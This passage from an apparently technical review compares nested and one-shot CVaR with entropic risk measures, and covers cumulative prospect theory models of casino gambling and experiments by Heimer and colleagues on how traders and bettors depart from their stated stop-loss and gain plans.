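### A remote loss carried back to the start

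The renewed allowance can make a nested planner extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show this by extending their two-stage tree. The choice at A stays the same, but both actions at B now also lead to a new state D with probability 0.1. From D she gets 0 with probability 0.9 and moves to E with probability 0.1. At E she loses 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets 0. The probability of losing 5 is therefore 0.001 from B and 0.0001 from A.

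The nested planner with α = 0.1 works backwards:

- At E, the loss of 5 fills the worst tenth of the distribution, so E is worth −5.
- At D, the worst tenth is the move to E, so D is worth −5.
- At B, the worst tenth is the move to D, whichever action she takes, so B is worth −5.
- At A, the worst tenth on the right is the move to B, so going right is worth −5.

She takes the sure loss of 4. Going right would have given her a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 5 with probability 0.0001. In the game, the adversary multiplies each of the four probabilities of 0.1 by ten, which makes the loss of 5 certain.

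Applying CVaR once to the total gives a very different score. If she plans to go right at both A and B, the worst tenth of her outcomes contains zeros and a probability of 0.0001 of losing 5, so the plan scores

0.0001 × (−5) / 0.1 = −0.005.

A precommitted planner accepts the sure loss of 4 only if her α is below 0.000125.

The example is striking partly because every branch on the way to the loss happens to have a probability exactly equal to α. At α = 0.11, a small share of the better outcomes enters the tail at every step. Going right then scores about −3.2, and the nested planner chooses it. At α = 0.2, going right scores about 0.7. Nested CVaR therefore doesn't always magnify remote losses this much, but the planner's choice can depend heavily on whether α is slightly above or below a branch's probability.

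Gagne and Dayan also compared the models in a gridworld, a small map on which an agent moves from cell to cell. The agent starts at the top left. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Every move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, the nested agent heads for the left exit from the start. The fixed CVaR agent sets off to the right but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The precommitted agent, whose policy comes from the flawed recursion, keeps heading right even in the bottom row. The differences shrink at higher and lower values of α. At α = 1 all three agents maximise the expectation, and as α approaches 0 all three consider only the worst case.

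### What α means in a nested measure

A nested measure applies α = 0.1 at each stage, rather than to the worst tenth of the person's possible totals. Consider a loss of 100 with probability 0.01. If a single draw decides it, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. Now suppose the loss occurs only if two successive draws both go badly, each with probability 0.1, and the person makes no decision between them. After a bad first draw, the CVaR is 100. At the start, a bad first draw makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so the nested value is also 100.

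The total loss has the same distribution in both cases, but its nested value is ten times higher in the second. Nested CVaR therefore cannot be a function of the total's distribution alone, so it is not the CVaR of the total at some other level. A planner who uses nested CVaR would pay up to 90 to have a single draw determine the loss, although this would not change the possible losses or their probabilities. Iancu and colleagues likewise say that risk managers find it hard to interpret a repeated measure even when they understand the measure itself.

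### Only two coherent measures escape

A risk measure is law-invariant if it gives the same score to any two outcomes with the same distribution. CVaR of the total is law-invariant but not time consistent, while nested CVaR is time consistent but, as the two draws show, not law-invariant. Uğurlu cites a theorem, due to Shapiro and to Kupper and Schachermayer, that the expectation and the worst case are the only coherent measures with both properties. A modeller who wants to model a person as moderately risk-averse and time consistent must therefore give up coherence or accept that the person's evaluation depends on how a risk unfolds.

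Dropping positive homogeneity lets in the family that corresponds to exponential utility, the entropic risk measures. For a cost Z and a parameter θ > 0,

ρ_θ(Z) = (1/θ) · log E[exp(θZ)].

This approaches the expectation as θ approaches 0, and the worst case as θ grows. It is time consistent because the logarithm of one step cancels against the exponential of the step before. If the person evaluates Z tomorrow and then evaluates the result today, she gets

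(1/θ) · log E[ exp( θ · (1/θ) · log E[exp(θZ) | tomorrow] ) ] = (1/θ) · log E[ E[exp(θZ) | tomorrow] ],

and the average of tomorrow's averages is the overall average, so this equals ρ_θ(Z). With θ = 0.05, the loss of 100 with probability 0.01 has a value of about 18.1, whether one draw decides it or two. The failure of positive homogeneity is just as easy to see. A loss of 10 with the same probability has a value of about 0.13, so making the loss ten times larger makes its value about 140 times larger.

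This strong dependence on the size of the stakes is also the main objection to the entropic measure. Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* that with this measure, as with concave utility functions generally, a little risk aversion over moderate costs implies unrealistically strong aversion over large ones. They add that the exponential can cause numerical problems, and that for small θ the measure is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, so it shares the weaknesses of judging risk by variance.

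### How far apart the two values can lie

The extended tree may suggest that nested CVaR is always more cautious than the CVaR of the total at the same α. Iancu and colleagues show that it isn't. For example, let a fair coin decide between two costs. After heads the cost is 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and after tails it is 40 for certain. With α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total is

(0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 40) / 0.5 = 52.

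The nested planner first values heads at 0.2 × 100 / 0.5 = 40. Tails is also worth 40, so her overall value is 40, less than the 52 found by averaging the worst half of all outcomes. That half includes every loss of 100 and none of the zeros, but the nested planner averages the loss with some of the zeros before she compares heads with tails.

Some combinations of measures give reliable bounds. Iancu and colleagues prove that using the expectation at one step and the original measure at the other never gives more than applying the original measure once to the total. In the coin example, both orders give 40. Using the worst case gives an upper bound, but only if it comes at the second step. CVaR at the first step and the worst case at the second gives 100, which is above 52. The reverse order gives 40, which is too low.

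They also construct the lowest coherent and time-consistent upper bound on the original measure. For every point in the tree, they list all the next-step probabilities implied by distributions in the original envelope, then let the adversary choose from each list separately. In their example with two moves, the chance of an upward move is either 0.4 or 0.6 throughout, which gives two distributions over the four possible histories. Letting the adversary choose separately at the start, after an upward move and after a downward move gives eight. The risky option's score before the first move rises from 48 to 60. This added caution makes the decision-maker consistent, because she now prefers the safe option, at 50, throughout. For CVaR, Iancu and colleagues report that this bound is a nested CVaR that becomes stricter over time.

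When costs are never negative, the gap between the two measures can be expressed as the smallest factor for which multiplying the lower measure by it gives at least the higher one in every case. Finding this factor is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large tree.

When nested CVaR uses the same α at each of T steps, the adversary can make no history more than 1/α^T times as likely, so the nested value of a cost can't exceed the CVaR of the total at level α^T. If costs are never negative, the nested value is therefore at most 1/α^{T−1} times the CVaR of the total at level α. The loss that depends on two draws reaches this limit at α = 0.1, where the nested value is 100 and the CVaR of the total is 10. The loss four steps away in the extended tree also reaches it, with values of 5 and 0.005, a ratio of 1,000.

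### Nesting as a model of people

The nested model is practical because a modeller can solve its Bellman equation by ordinary dynamic programming, without adding a running total or a changing risk level to the state. This matters for inverse methods, which may have to solve the planning problem many times while they search for preferences that fit. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues use a nested measure in their driving study. A person also needs little memory to follow the model. A driver, for example, needs to know the traffic around her and the values of the situations that could come next, but not how much time she has already lost.

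The axiomatic case is weaker when the subject is a person. Singh and colleagues recommend time consistency for automatic controllers but say that human behaviour may or may not have this property. If someone abandons her plans, anyone using a nested model with stable preferences has to explain the change as a mistake or as the effect of something missing from the state.

The most serious objection is that the model's caution tends to grow with the number of steps. Managers told Iancu and colleagues something similar: they felt that compounding risk over time could produce overly conservative assessments. Suppose a commuter makes ten independent trips, each of which takes 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 30 minutes with probability 0.2. At α = 0.2 the CVaR of one trip is 30 minutes, so the nested value of all ten is 300, the total if every trip were slow. The probability of that is about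 one in ten million. The mean total is 140 minutes and the CVaR of the total is about 176, because slow and fast trips mostly offset each other. The nested value doesn't account for this offsetting, however many trips she makes.

The commuter's trips provide natural steps, but in driving or investing the modeller has to choose how finely to divide time. The loss that took one draw or two shows that this choice can change the value of the same risk tenfold. Raising α when the steps are shorter can correct for this, but the right increase depends on the task, so no fixed rule converts an α estimated with one step length into the α for another. For that loss, replacing one step at α = 0.1 with two steps at √0.1, or about 0.32, keeps the value at 10. The same square-root correction fails for two of the commuter's trips, where the CVaR of the total at α = 0.2 is 44 minutes, while nesting at √0.2,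 or about 0.45, gives about 38.

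## Prospect theory applied over several steps

A person who judges outcomes by CVaR with α below 1 refuses every fair bet, whether she applies the measure once or step by step. So neither version can explain why people gamble. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) cites industry figures showing that 55 million Americans made 376 million trips to casinos in 2007. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, gives extra weight to unlikely gains as well as unlikely losses, so it can describe someone who buys both a lottery ticket and insurance. Over several steps, CPT also produces changes of plan, which in the casino can almost reverse what the person first intended.

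### How CPT scores a gamble

CPT counts outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A value function turns each gain or loss x into a number:

v(x) = x^η for x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for x < 0.

(The exponent η is written α in the literature, but here α already denotes the CVaR level.) With η below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further she is from the reference point. She therefore prefers a sure gain of 500 to an even chance of 1,000, but prefers an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500. The loss aversion parameter λ is above 1, and a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size.

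A second function distorts probabilities:

w(P) = P^δ / (P^δ + (1 − P)^δ)^(1/δ).

At δ = 1 there is no distortion. With a lower δ, small probabilities count for more than their size and moderate or large ones for less. For δ = 0.5 the weights are:

| Probability | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.131 | 0.168 | 0.213 | 0.243 | 0.268 | 0.354 | 1 |

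CPT applies w to cumulative probabilities. The weight on a gain is w(chance of that gain or better) minus w(chance of something strictly better). Losses are weighted the same way, counting from the worst outcome up. The score is the sum of each outcome's weight times its value. CPT never ranks a gamble above another that is better in every respect, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 theory could do so because it distorted each probability separately.

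The weights don't represent mistaken beliefs. Someone who prefers a 0.001 chance of 5,000 to a sure 5 still knows that the chance is 0.001. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject had η = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and δ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Barberis sets δ to the average, 0.65, for both gains and losses.

### Two reasons for a change of mind

If the reference point stays at its starting value and δ = 1, the score is the expected value of v applied to the total. This is expected utility with an unusually shaped utility function, so the person never wants to change her plan. Any inconsistency has to come from the weights or from a moving reference point.

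The weights change as the probabilities change. At the start, the chance of five wins in a row is 1/32, and the gambler overweights it by a factor of about four. After four wins, the chance of winning the same prize is 1/2, which she underweights at 0.354.

A moving reference point can make a person abandon a plan even when she doesn't distort probabilities. Suppose η = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and δ = 1, and a person must take one fair bet of a dollar and may then take another. At the start, she plans to take the second bet if she loses the first, because stopping at a loss of 1 is worth −2.25, while betting again leaves her at −2 or 0 with equal chances, which is worth −2.07. But if her reference point moves to her remaining wealth after the loss, stopping is worth 0 and the second bet is worth (1 − 2.25)/2 = −0.625, so she declines it.

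Barberis and the papers that extend his model all fix the reference point at the money the gambler had when she entered. His reason is that we ask a friend back from a casino how much she won that evening, rather than on each game. This assumption is plausible for one evening, but less obviously so for an investor who holds shares for years. A fixed reference point also means that the gambler, unlike the naive CVaR planner, must keep track of her winnings, because the same bet can attract someone who is 2 down but not someone who is 2 up.

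### Five fair bets

In Barberis's casino, the gambler can take up to five bets in a row, each with an even chance of winning or losing a fixed stake. She leaves when she refuses a bet or after the fifth. His main example has η = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5. He sets the stake at 10 dollars, but its size doesn't affect any choice, so we use 1.

A single bet scores 0.354 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.18, so the gambler refuses it. She would also refuse five bets if she had to play them all, because every possible gain would be matched by an equally likely loss that counted for more. The casino, however, lets her leave early.

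Barberis scored every plan that depends only on the number of bets played and the winnings so far. The best plan is to leave after losing the first bet, to leave if earlier winnings fall back to zero, and otherwise to play all five bets. Under this plan she loses 1 with probability 1/2, breaks even with probability 10/32, and wins 1, 3 or 5 with probabilities 2/32, 3/32 and 1/32. The mean is still zero, but the distribution is positively skewed because she can lose at most 1 and can win up to 5.

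To score the plan, begin with the largest gain. Winning 5 gets the weight w(1/32) = 0.131. Winning 3 gets w(4/32) − w(1/32) = 0.082, and winning 1 gets w(6/32) − w(4/32) = 0.030. The values of 5 and 3 are 4.61 and 2.84, so the total is

0.131 × 4.61 + 0.082 × 2.84 + 0.030 × 1 − 1.5 × 0.354 = 0.34.

The prize of 5 contributes 0.60, more than the 0.53 that she subtracts for the loss. By choosing when to stop, she has turned bets with no skew into a positively skewed gamble, much like a lottery ticket.

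### What the naive gambler does

Suppose a naive gambler enters with this plan and loses the first bet. Leaving now means a certain loss of 1, which scores −1.5. One more bet would leave her at −2 or 0, which scores −1.5 × 1.93 × 0.354 = −1.02, so she stays.

Evaluated from the start, the same comparison favoured leaving after a loss, which contributed −1.5 × 0.354 = −0.53 to the plan's score. One more bet would have replaced a 1/2 chance of losing 1 with a 1/4 chance of losing 2, contributing −1.5 × 1.93 × 0.268 = −0.78. Betting again halves the chance of ending with a loss in both calculations. After a loss, it lowers that chance from certainty to 1/2 and reduces the weight by almost two thirds, which is enough to make up for the larger loss. From the start, it lowers the chance from 1/2 to 1/4 and reduces the weight by only a quarter, which is not enough.

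The same drop in weight from certainty to an even chance makes her leave early when she is winning. She planned to stay for the prize of 5, but after three wins in a row, leaving scores 2.84 and the best way of playing on scores 2.73, so she takes the 3 and leaves.

Repeating these comparisons at every point gives her actual behaviour. She leaves after three bets if she is ahead, leaves after four if she is level, and plays to the end if she is behind. The totals in the planned and actual cases have these probabilities:

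| Total | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 0 | 0 | 16/32 | 10/32 | 2/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 |
| As played | 1/32 | 5/32 | 4/32 | 6/32 | 12/32 | 4/32 | 0 |

Her actual behavior has a value of −0.71 when evaluated at the entrance, so she would have stayed at home had she known how she would play. She expected to play 2.2 bets on average but plays 3.8. Barberis finds that for most parameter values the naive gambler plays longer than one who keeps to the plan, and so loses more on average in a real casino, where each bet has a negative mean.

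A precommitted gambler needs a way to make herself leave. Barberis suggests that people who bring a small amount of cash and leave their bank card at home are doing this. The method works only against losses, but she needs it most then, because her plan conflicts with later temptation after every loss and at only a few points after gains. When she is winning, the casino has its own reason to help her keep to her plan, since it doesn't want winners to go home. Barberis offers this as an explanation for the free meals and rooms that some casinos give winners.

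### The sophisticated gambler stays out

The sophisticated gambler works backwards from the fifth bet. In the example, she sees that if she lost the first two bets, she would play on to the end. After losing the first bet, she would therefore value continuing at −1.65 and leaving at −1.5, so she would leave. She would also leave after winning the first bet. Entering therefore amounts to a single fair bet, which she values at −0.18, so she refuses.

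Barberis explains such refusals more generally. A sophisticated gambler knows that if she enters she will play longer when losing than when winning. This gives her a negatively skewed distribution, with a small chance of a large loss, and she overweights that chance. He repeated the exercise for 8,000 combinations of the three parameters:

- The naive and precommitted gamblers, who solve the same problem at the door, enter in 1,813 cases.
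- In 1,021 of these they plan to stop when losing and continue when winning. In the other 792 they plan the reverse.
- Once inside, the naive gambler stays longer when losing in all 1,813.
- The sophisticated gambler enters in 753 cases, all far from Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

Later summaries sometimes describe her as never entering, which is too strong. The counts come from an evenly spaced grid, not a population, so they don't estimate how many people would gamble. At the median estimates, nobody enters a casino with five bets, but Barberis shows that 26 bets are enough for the naive gambler to enter, because a longer evening allows a larger and less likely prize.

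The gambler can also enter without probability weighting. With η = 0.5, δ = 1 and λ = 1.2, she enters planning to play on when losing, because with such a low η a large loss is hardly worse to her than a small one. She then keeps to her plan because nothing in her evaluation changes as she plays.

### Coins, histories and longer evenings

Searching through every plan soon becomes impractical. In *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) report that this search took 39 seconds for five bets and 27 hours for seven, and they estimate 300 days for eight. The target that made the precommitted CVaR problem manageable doesn't help here, because no single utility function reproduces the distorted weights. Hu and colleagues instead choose the probability distribution of the final total first, then look for a plan that produces it. Without a deadline, a gambler who may toss coins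 to decide whether to stop can produce any distribution over whole dollars with a mean of zero. A deadline adds further constraints, which they work out. Their method takes about seven hours for 50 bets.

The coins simplify the mathematics and can also improve the plan. Under CPT, a coin toss between two plans can be better than either plan, because it may turn a moderate chance into a small one that gets extra weight. This can't happen under expected utility, where the toss is worth the average of the two plans. Under CPT, a plan that depends on the whole history of wins and losses can also be better than one that depends only on current winnings. Coin tosses at the current position can always replace such a plan, but such a plan can't always replace the coin tosses, so the best plan with coins is at least as good as the best plan without them.

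How much allowing coin tosses matters depends on the parameters. In Barberis's example, the best plan with coin tosses is nearly identical to his. It adds a chance of under 4 per cent of leaving at two points before the last bet, and raises the score only in the fifth decimal place. With two bets, η = δ = 0.5 and λ = 1, allowing a coin toss nearly doubles the score.

Hu and colleagues also show that, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a gambler who can toss a biased coin to decide whether to play will enter a casino that offers only one bet. If she plays with probability q, her score is w(q/2) for the gain minus 2.25 × w(q/2) for the loss, with δ = 0.61 in the first term and 0.69 in the second. As q shrinks, the first term falls more slowly than the second, but it becomes larger only when q is below about one in 13,000. A gambler who "enters" in this sense therefore almost always goes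 home without betting. The result also depends on the small gap between 0.61 and 0.69. With 0.65 for both, the casino must offer at least 25 bets before she will enter, and with the two values swapped it must offer at least 39.

With ten bets and λ = 1.5, the gambler's precommitted plan depends mainly on how η compares with δ. At η = 0.95 and δ = 0.5, she stops when losing and mostly continues when winning. At η = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, she does the reverse. When both are 0.5, she again stops when losing, but she is more likely than in the first case to leave with a gain. When both are 0.95, she is nearly risk-neutral apart from her loss aversion, and she does not start betting.

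He, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling*, remove the deadline. Suppose the gambler plans to leave when she has lost 1 or won a. With fair bets she reaches a first with probability 1/(a + 1), and for large a the weight on this is close to a^(−δ). The gain side of her score is then about

a^η × a^(−δ) = a^(η−δ),

which grows without limit when η is greater than δ. Her possible loss doesn't grow at all. Whatever target she chooses, a higher one eventually scores better, so she has no best plan, only a direction: stop at a small loss and let the gains run. Most published estimates of the parameters satisfy this condition, including Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88 and 0.61. The direction agrees with Barberis's five-bet plan, but the infinite score is a warning against using the power function for very large prizes, since nobody has measured how people value those.

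### Does the naive gambler ever stop?

In 2015 Ebert and Strack reached a striking conclusion about naive gamblers with CPT preferences: they never stop of their own accord, whether they are winning or losing. The argument rests on small, skewed gambles. Suppose the gambler has already won a good deal and can build a fair gamble that gains (1 − p)ε with probability p and loses pε otherwise. If ε is tiny, her value function is almost a straight line over this range, with some slope v′. Taking the gamble then changes her score by about

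v′ × ε × (w(p) − p).

This is positive for any long shot, because w(p) exceeds p when p is small. She therefore always prefers some gamble to leaving. She intends to stop after that gamble, but by then another one is available.

The proof requires that the gambler can make her stakes as small as she likes, which a casino with a minimum stake doesn't allow. With a fixed stake of 1, a long shot must have a large prize, and the curvature of the value function then makes the gamble less attractive. A long shot also takes time to construct. Barberis's naive gambler leaves after three wins because, with two bets left, no available gamble is skewed enough to be preferable to keeping the 3 she already has.

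Ebert and Strack also assume that the gambler cannot toss a coin to decide whether to stop. According to Hu and colleagues, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2017 that a naive gambler who may toss a coin can stop with positive probability, even if her stakes can be arbitrarily small. With a coin, her best choice may be to stop with some probability, so showing that stopping for certain is not the best choice no longer proves that she plays on.

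Part of the same conclusion holds in other models, but for a different reason. With a fixed stake and no deadline, He and colleagues find that when η exceeds δ, a naive gambler without a coin plays forever because she is attracted by very large prizes. When a best plan does exist, she still continues with some probability after any gain if she overweights small chances of gains. If δ is also smaller for gains than for losses, she does the same after any loss.

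In one of their examples, the gambler always plans to risk just one more dollar, even as her losses mount. At the start, she plans to leave once she has lost $1. If she loses $1, her new best plan ends at a loss of $2 with probability 0.92 and with a gain otherwise. At a loss of $5, her new plan ends at a loss of $6 with probability 0.98.

Hu and colleagues' calculations with up to 20 bets are closest to an actual evening. There, a naive gambler who enters stops after gains but never while she is losing. The finding that she plays on after losses therefore holds up under fixed stakes, deadlines and coins, at least over the parameter values that these papers examine. The finding that she also plays on after every gain requires either tiny stakes or unlimited time. (Experiments that ask people for their plans before they bet, and trading records, provide a test of this.)

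### Unfair odds

Real casinos offer bets with a negative mean. Barberis tried a 0.46 chance of winning and got results similar to those for fair bets. He also removed the deadline, set the chance at 0.45, and required the gambler to leave if she lost 100 stakes. With his usual parameters and a stake of 10 dollars, she plans to leave when she has won 70 dollars or lost 10. She finds this plan attractive even though her probability of reaching 70 first is only about 0.056 and she loses about 5.50 dollars on average. If she is naive, she keeps playing after losing the 10 dollars, and when she is behind she leaves only if her losses reach the limit of 1,000 dollars.

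*Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) solves the problem without a deadline for the precommitted gambler, again allowing coins. The infinite scores disappear for Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and for two other common ones. Because the bets are unfair, the chance of ever reaching a gain of n shrinks by at least a constant factor with each extra dollar. The weight on that chance also shrinks geometrically, while the value n^η grows slowly, so very distant targets stop being worthwhile. The infinite scores came from fair odds, which no casino offers, so this result makes the model more credible.

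Small changes in the odds have large effects. In one example, lowering the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.49 reduces the gambler's best score from 0.063 to 0.006. She is also more likely to stop after winning the first bet, with probability 0.58 compared with 0.27 when the bets are fair. She plays between five and six bets on average. If the chance of winning is 1/3, she doesn't enter.

Hu and Zhou also report that with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates the gambler stays out when the chance of winning is below 0.3563. This is hard to reconcile with their own theorem for power weighting functions, which implies that anyone whose δ is smaller for gains than for losses enters at any odds. The disagreement matters little in practice, because at a chance of 0.35 a single bet scores above zero only if she first tosses a biased coin that lets her play less than once in a million tosses.

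### Folding prospect theory back

All these gamblers apply CPT to the distribution of the final total. Some learning algorithms instead work backward, applying CPT one step at a time, as nested CVaR does with CVaR. This makes the evaluation time consistent in both cases.

However, folding back almost eliminates the weight on the jackpot. Each win on the way to 5 gets the weight of an even chance, 0.354, and five of these multiplied together make 0.0055. The jackpot's true probability is 0.031, and CPT applied once gives it a weight of 0.131. As a result, the skew no longer makes the casino attractive. With Barberis's parameters, his plan of stopping after losses scores 0.34 when the gambler evaluates the total, but −0.38 under folded-back CPT.

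Perhaps surprisingly, this gambler chooses to play with these parameters. Her best plan is to leave as soon as she is ahead and to keep playing while she is behind. This gives her a 5/8 chance of winning 1 and a small chance of losing 3 or 5. Repeated weighting reduces the influence of the large losses, just as it does for the jackpot, so the plan has a value of 0.14. Applying CPT once to the total gives −0.98. The naive gambler ends up doing nearly the same thing without having planned it, so an observer who saw only the bets could easily confuse the two.

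The result changes again if the reference point moves to her current winnings before every bet. The last bet then scores −0.18 whatever she has won or lost so far, so she would refuse it. The option of playing it therefore adds nothing to the bet before, which she also refuses, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet. With λ above 1 and the same weighting for gains and losses, a person who evaluates bets in this way never enters a casino that offers even bets, however many it offers.

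## What people plan and what they then do

In Barberis's casino model, the naive gambler plans to leave if she loses, but stays when she does. It is hard to check whether real people do this because betting and trading records usually show what people did, not what they had planned. Hey and Lotito (2007) point out in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* that asking people about their plans also has problems. People have no reason to state a plan honestly unless the experimenter enforces it, and enforcing it prevents them from changing their minds. Asking may also prompt people to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have.

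### Traders who must file a plan

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) uses data from an online broker that requires a plan for every position. To open a position, a trader must set a gain limit and a loss limit, and the broker closes the position automatically if the price reaches either. Until then, she can move the limits or close the position herself. The data cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries and 15.6 million positions between 2013 and 2015. Most positions were bets on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money.

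Heimer and colleagues call a plan "loss-exit" if the loss limit is closer to the opening price than the gain limit, and "gain-exit" if the loss limit is further away. Loss-exit was the most frequent plan for 46 per cent of traders and gain-exit for 32 per cent. The other 22 per cent mostly set equal distances, the broker's default. The gap is smaller when counting positions instead of traders, with 39 per cent of positions loss-exit and 34 per cent gain-exit.

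Traders' next actions were much more one-sided. When a position was losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Positions that began with a loss-exit plan followed almost the same pattern. Among positions with unequal limits, the median gain limit at opening was 3.9 percentage points larger than the loss limit, after allowing for borrowing, but at closing the loss limit was 5.5 points larger.

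This also reversed the skew of the returns, from 0.3 in simulations of the original plans to −3.29 in the actual returns. Traders closed fewer than 40 per cent of positions at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains.

These records can't fully show that preferences changed. A trader may move a limit because she has learned something about the currency, although half of all positions lasted less than four hours, which left little time for news. She may also be overconfident about her forecasts, or she may set the limits without much thought because she knows she can move them later.

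### Fair bets, with and without a binding plan

To remove these doubts, Heimer and colleagues ran experiments with known odds. Altogether 2,621 people took part, 295 of them in the main experiment, which offered bets of 50 cents with an even chance of doubling or losing the money. Each person took part in one of three versions:

- One-Shot (97 people): they accept or refuse a single bet.
- Sequential (99 people): they can take up to 26 bets, see each result, and stop whenever they like.
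- Hard Plan (99 people): they face the same 26 bets but first set a gain limit and a loss limit. They then decide whether to start, and the experiment stops them automatically at either limit.

The figures here come from the 2023 working paper. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) has the same main findings.

In the Sequential version, 82 per cent of participants took the first bet, and in Hard Plan 95 per cent did. The rate in One-Shot was at least 20 percentage points lower than in either. The possibility of further bets therefore made the first one more attractive, as it does for Barberis's gambler.

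Of those who started in Hard Plan, 84 per cent had set a loss-exit plan and 7 per cent a gain-exit plan. The average gain limit was $7.99 and the average loss limit $4.20. These limits are wide for 50-cent bets, so someone with limits of $8 and $4 would reach the gain limit about once in 660 attempts and the loss limit about once in eight, and would otherwise play all 26 rounds. The average plan is much closer to playing every round than to the five-bet plan of leaving after the first loss.

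The first bet gives the cleanest comparison between plans and behaviour, because chance alone decides who wins it. Under the Hard Plan limits, people who won the first bet would have been 12 percentage points more likely than those who lost it to continue beyond round three. In the Sequential version, winners were 27 points less likely to continue. The gap in actual behaviour stayed above 20 points until round six and then faded. The planned gap was small, so most of the reversal comes from what people did rather than what they planned.

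The plans would have led to a final loss 49 per cent of the time and a final gain 40 per cent of the time. Sequential players ended with a loss less often (36 per cent) and a gain more often (48 per cent), but the distribution of their totals had a longer tail of large losses.

The plans and the behaviour come from different people, so this comparison shows a difference between groups but doesn't show that any one person changed her mind. The groups also differ slightly in who chose to start. To check whether this could explain the result, Heimer and colleagues assumed that everyone who stayed out of the Sequential version would have made a loss-exit plan, and removed a matching number of such plans from the other group. The difference remained.

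A further experiment compared the plans of 149 people with what they then did. Participants set their limits before learning whether these would be binding or "soft", which gave them a reason to state them honestly. Once they knew, they decided whether to start betting. Among those who reached a soft limit, 81 per cent carried on. This is direct evidence of broken plans, but it concerns only people who continued past a limit, so it can't show how many winners left too early.

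### Do people foresee the change?

A naive planner sees no need for a binding limit, so Heimer and colleagues take the rise in entry from 82 to 95 per cent as evidence that some people are sophisticated.

Soft limits attracted about as many people as binding ones, even though a sophisticated planner should realise that a limit she can ignore won't stop her. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", in which people know they need help but overestimate how much a soft limit will provide. Alternatively, the question about limits may draw attention to an appealing way to play, which would raise entry even among people with no foresight. Entry rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

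Heimer and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for why people start. Effort already put into a plan does not explain it, because entry was still 96 per cent when people were asked to decide before they set their limits. A belief that a clever plan raises average winnings does not explain it either, because telling people that no plan can do so made no difference.

### Which theories fit the reversal

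Expected utility cannot explain a change of plan. Rank-dependent utility, which distorts probabilities but has no reference point, allows changes of plan, but it fails because it doesn't make both the plan and the behaviour depend on whether the person is winning or losing. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate payoffs, predicts that people would refuse these bets, and that most of those who did start would not depart from their plans differently after gains than after losses.

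Another familiar explanation, myopic loss aversion, does not fit this case because the bets are fair and people saw every result. It applies when a person who dislikes losses accepts a series of favourable bets because she will check the result only at the end, when a loss over the whole series is less likely than a loss on one bet. Heimer and colleagues also reject versions of prospect theory in which people judge each bet in isolation or fail to foresee that their reference point will move.

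CPT applied to the running total fits best, since Barberis's casino model predicts both the plans to stop after losses and the reversal. Heimer and colleagues tested whether the positive skew of these plans attracts people by offering 148 new participants a sure amount or one of two single-draw gambles, one with the skew of the Hard Plan strategies and one with the skew of Sequential play. About three quarters gambled, and 77 per cent of those chose the gamble with the Hard Plan skew.

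The fit is only to the direction of the effects, because the experiment didn't estimate each person's loss aversion or probability weighting. Heimer and colleagues also don't compare every possible theory. They cite parallel work by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Frey and Köster, who study similar stopping problems using salience theory, in which outcomes that stand out get extra weight.

The comparison also leaves out CVaR, but the results are evidence against it for these bets. With α below 1, someone who uses CVaR refuses both a single fair bet and any sequence of them, so she should not become more willing to start when more bets are available. If she applies the measure again at each step or uses nested evaluation, her past winnings shouldn't affect her next choice, yet people in the experiment were more likely to stop after a win. The overall level of risk-taking is less informative because it depends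 on the wording. When the choice no longer began with money participants already held, only 24 per cent took the single bet, although the differences between the versions remained.

### Which choice is the mistake

If a person's plan and her later choice differ, we can't say that she is worse off without deciding which one reflects what she wants. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) doesn't settle this, because it attributes both to psychological distortions. It explains the plan by the extra weight people give to small probabilities, and the later choice largely by the shape of the value function, which makes people cautious when they are ahead and willing to gamble when they are behind. To decide between the two, Heimer and colleagues adopted Bernheim and Taubinsky's method of presenting the same options in a different way and checking which choice people still make.

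In another version, 160 people played the first round as in the Sequential version. Each person then stated the most she was willing to win or lose in total, including the first-round result. Someone who had lost 50 cents could leave by naming 50 cents as her maximum loss, so the options were the same as before. With this wording, people again favoured loss-exit strategies. The gain limits they set were 2.4 times their loss limits after a first-round loss and 3.3 times after a first-round gain, but the difference between these ratios could easily be due to chance.

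Heimer and colleagues conclude that the original plan is the right benchmark and that departures from it are costly. In simulations based on CPT, a sophisticated person would pay up to 83 cents, or 166 per cent of the one-round stake, for a binding plan. A naive person who starts and then deviates loses the equivalent of up to a dollar.

These figures support this benchmark less than they appear to. The new question, like the planning question, asks for a maximum gain and a maximum loss. The answers may agree because this format leads people to give high gain limits, whatever they would prefer on reflection. The experiment does show that wording can reverse a choice made after a loss, which matters to anyone who treats such choices as evidence of a fixed attitude to risk.

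### Sorting people into planners

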